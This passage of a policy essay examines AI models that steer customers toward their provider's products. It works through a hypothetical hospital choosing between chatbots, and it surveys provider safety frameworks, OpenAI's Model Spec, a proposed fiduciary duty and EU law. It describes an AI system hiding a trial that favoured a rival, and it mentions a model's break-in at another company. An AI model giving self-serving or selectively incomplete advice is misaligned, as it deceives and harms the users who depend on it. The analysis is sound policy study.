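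Other rules deal with lock-in. In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to protect themselves against dependence on one AI supplier through contract terms covering, for example, price transparency and the transfer of data and models elsewhere. The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers since September 2025. Providers must let customers take their data with them, may require no more than two months' notice, and, from 12 January 2027, may not charge for switching. The law does not mention chatbots, but it would probably cover AI systems sold as cloud services.

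Portability rules reduce only part of the switching cost. They could save the hospital from paying A's provider for its own records, but the hospital would still have to rebuild its connecting software and retrain its staff. A right to export data is little use if nobody has checked that a rival system can use the exported files. The hospital could check this during the trial by loading a sample of A's stored corrections into B.

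### What providers test and promise

Providers can change a model's behaviour for all its users at once. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to Google's rules on severe risks. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026), sets the threshold at models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, to a degree that would reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage.

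Google tests a new model before its first release and sets an alert level below the threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, Google may release it only after deciding that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind tests for manipulation by running experiments on human participants with the method that Akbulut and colleagues used (Google DeepMind, 2026).

This process would probably not catch a version of A that talks hospitals out of leaving. Google's threshold covers misuse by people who intend harm, not a provider's model promoting the provider's own products. The harm from one bad purchase is also far too small to count as severe. Even for models that reach the threshold, Google may take into account that a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, so one company's low standards can lead another to relax its own. *Google DeepMind’s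 Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, finds the new version better than the last but objects that it still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk and might now see it as a broader matter for society and regulators.

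That had apparently not changed by early December 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but the reasons were a new model's hacking abilities and an unreleased model's break-in at another company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework on 1 September, and no replacement seems to have appeared since.

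OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, are much more relevant to the hospital's problem. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) forbids models to pursue their own preservation or revenue for OpenAI or any other maker of language models. Neither users nor developers can override these rules. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan. The model should explain both plans and point out that the free one may be enough.

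The same document gives other companies more freedom. In another example, a shop tells an OpenAI model to steer customers towards the shop's own products, and the model is supposed to comply. If A's provider is a software company that builds on an OpenAI model, it could presumably tell A to steer the hospital towards A.

In the Model Spec's "red-line principles", OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), but *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the red lines did not change. The 2025 version makes this set of promises for consumer products, and only encourages outside developers and the administrators of organisations' accounts to follow them.

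A rule for how a model should behave does not guarantee that the model will follow it. The 2025 Model Spec says that OpenAI's released models do not yet fully follow it, and Dubash and Friedler found the strongest bias towards a company's own products in OpenAI's models. Providers could make compliance easier to check by publishing a swap test with each new model. The test would measure how much the model's advice on buying AI systems changes when only the company names are changed.

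### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors must put their clients' and patients' interests before their own, and can be sued if they do not. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes a similar fiduciary duty for chatbots. Erickson argues that providers design chatbots to behave like trusted advisers, and that people are easy to exploit when they rely on an adviser who knows more than they do. Under this duty, a chatbot would have to act in good faith in the user's interest, protect private information and disclose conflicts of interest. It might have to refuse to advise if a conflict was serious enough.

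Erickson suggests requiring disclosure whenever a reasonable person would think that a chatbot's ownership, finances or political incentives compromised its advice. A chatbot would clearly have to disclose its stake before comparing itself with a rival. The duty would also bar it from leaving out a trial that favoured the rival.

One objection is that a chatbot is a tool, like a hammer, and nobody expects loyalty from a tool. Erickson replies that hammers do not give personal advice on every part of life, and that the duty of loyalty could fall on the companies that build and deploy chatbots. Another objection is that the duty would be impractical or hold the industry back. Erickson points out that law firms and medical practices could have said the same, but they manage. A third is that a loyal chatbot might become overbearing, for instance by refusing to discuss vaping. Erickson answers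 that it should warn and advise but leave most decisions to the user, though he accepts that the line will be hard to draw.

A further difficulty is that companies also have duties to their shareholders. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen made this objection in 2019 to a similar proposal for social media companies, whose profits depended on the conduct the duty was meant to restrain. The problem seems smaller for a provider funded by subscriptions than for one funded by advertising, but the subscription provider still loses £100,000 a year when A honestly recommends B.

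Proof would also be difficult. A patient can show that a surgeon took money from an implant's maker, but A's bias may have come from training, with no payment or instruction to find, and may be visible only in the average of thousands of answers. A court could look at swap tests across many conversations, but these would establish only a general bias, not that it changed this hospital's decision. The duty also leaves open whose interests count when A advises an employee whose interests differ from the hospital's.

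### What the law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulation by AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must then take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm to someone or be reasonably likely to.

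Suppose the hospital is in the EU and A persuades it to renew by leaving out the trial that favoured B. The omission might count as deceptive. The provider need not have intended any harm, although an accidental slant from training is harder to call a "purposefully" manipulative technique. The harm condition could also be met, because 300 extra faulty letters a year might well injure a patient. A regulator would still have to show that A's advice changed the decision, and the committee could say it had other reasons.

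Most self-promotion does much less damage. If an AI system talks a small law firm into paying £2,000 a year too much for help with emails, few people would call the harm significant. If it does this to 10,000 firms, they lose £20 million a year between them. The Act refers to harm to groups of persons, so a regulator could try to add such losses together, but that may not work for many small losses to businesses. The Act's preamble says that ordinary commercial practices such as lawful advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Another part of the Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, but a manager may already know this, and it doesn't reveal A's stake.

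The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers some earlier stages of the problem. Providers of the most capable models can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Signatories must always assess four risks. One is harmful manipulation, which includes strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision makers, especially where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. An official choosing an AI system for a national health service might count as a high-stakes decision maker, but the manager of one hospital probably would not. OpenAI signed the code, so it has agreed to assess manipulation for the EU even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. Providers carry out the assessment themselves, as Google does under its own framework.

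Consumer law has a lower threshold for harm. EU rules forbid businesses to mislead consumers, including by leaving out important information, and require search services to disclose paid rankings. These rules would help someone choosing a chatbot subscription at home, but they would not help a hospital. For business customers, a separate EU directive requires that advertising comparing competitors not mislead and that it compare relevant, verifiable features objectively. A's two-page paper might well fail that test, but a court would first have to accept that the paper was advertising by A's provider, even though the hospital had asked for it.

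Competition law directly restricts companies from favouring their own products, but only if they are powerful. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own shopping comparison service more prominently than its rivals' in search results. The Digital Markets Act now forbids the largest platforms to rank their own products more favourably than rivals' on designated services. The Commission can designate search engines and virtual assistants, so a chatbot could qualify. A provider with a small market share may favour itself without breaking either set of rules.

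Authorities would also have to decide what equal treatment means when a chatbot gives one recommendation and no visible ranking. One workable standard is a swap test, in which the recommendation should stay the same when the companies' names are swapped but the facts are not. Enforcement is also slow. Google appealed against the 2017 fine, and the EU's highest court did not uphold it until 2024. In that time, a hospital on three-year contracts would have renewed twice.
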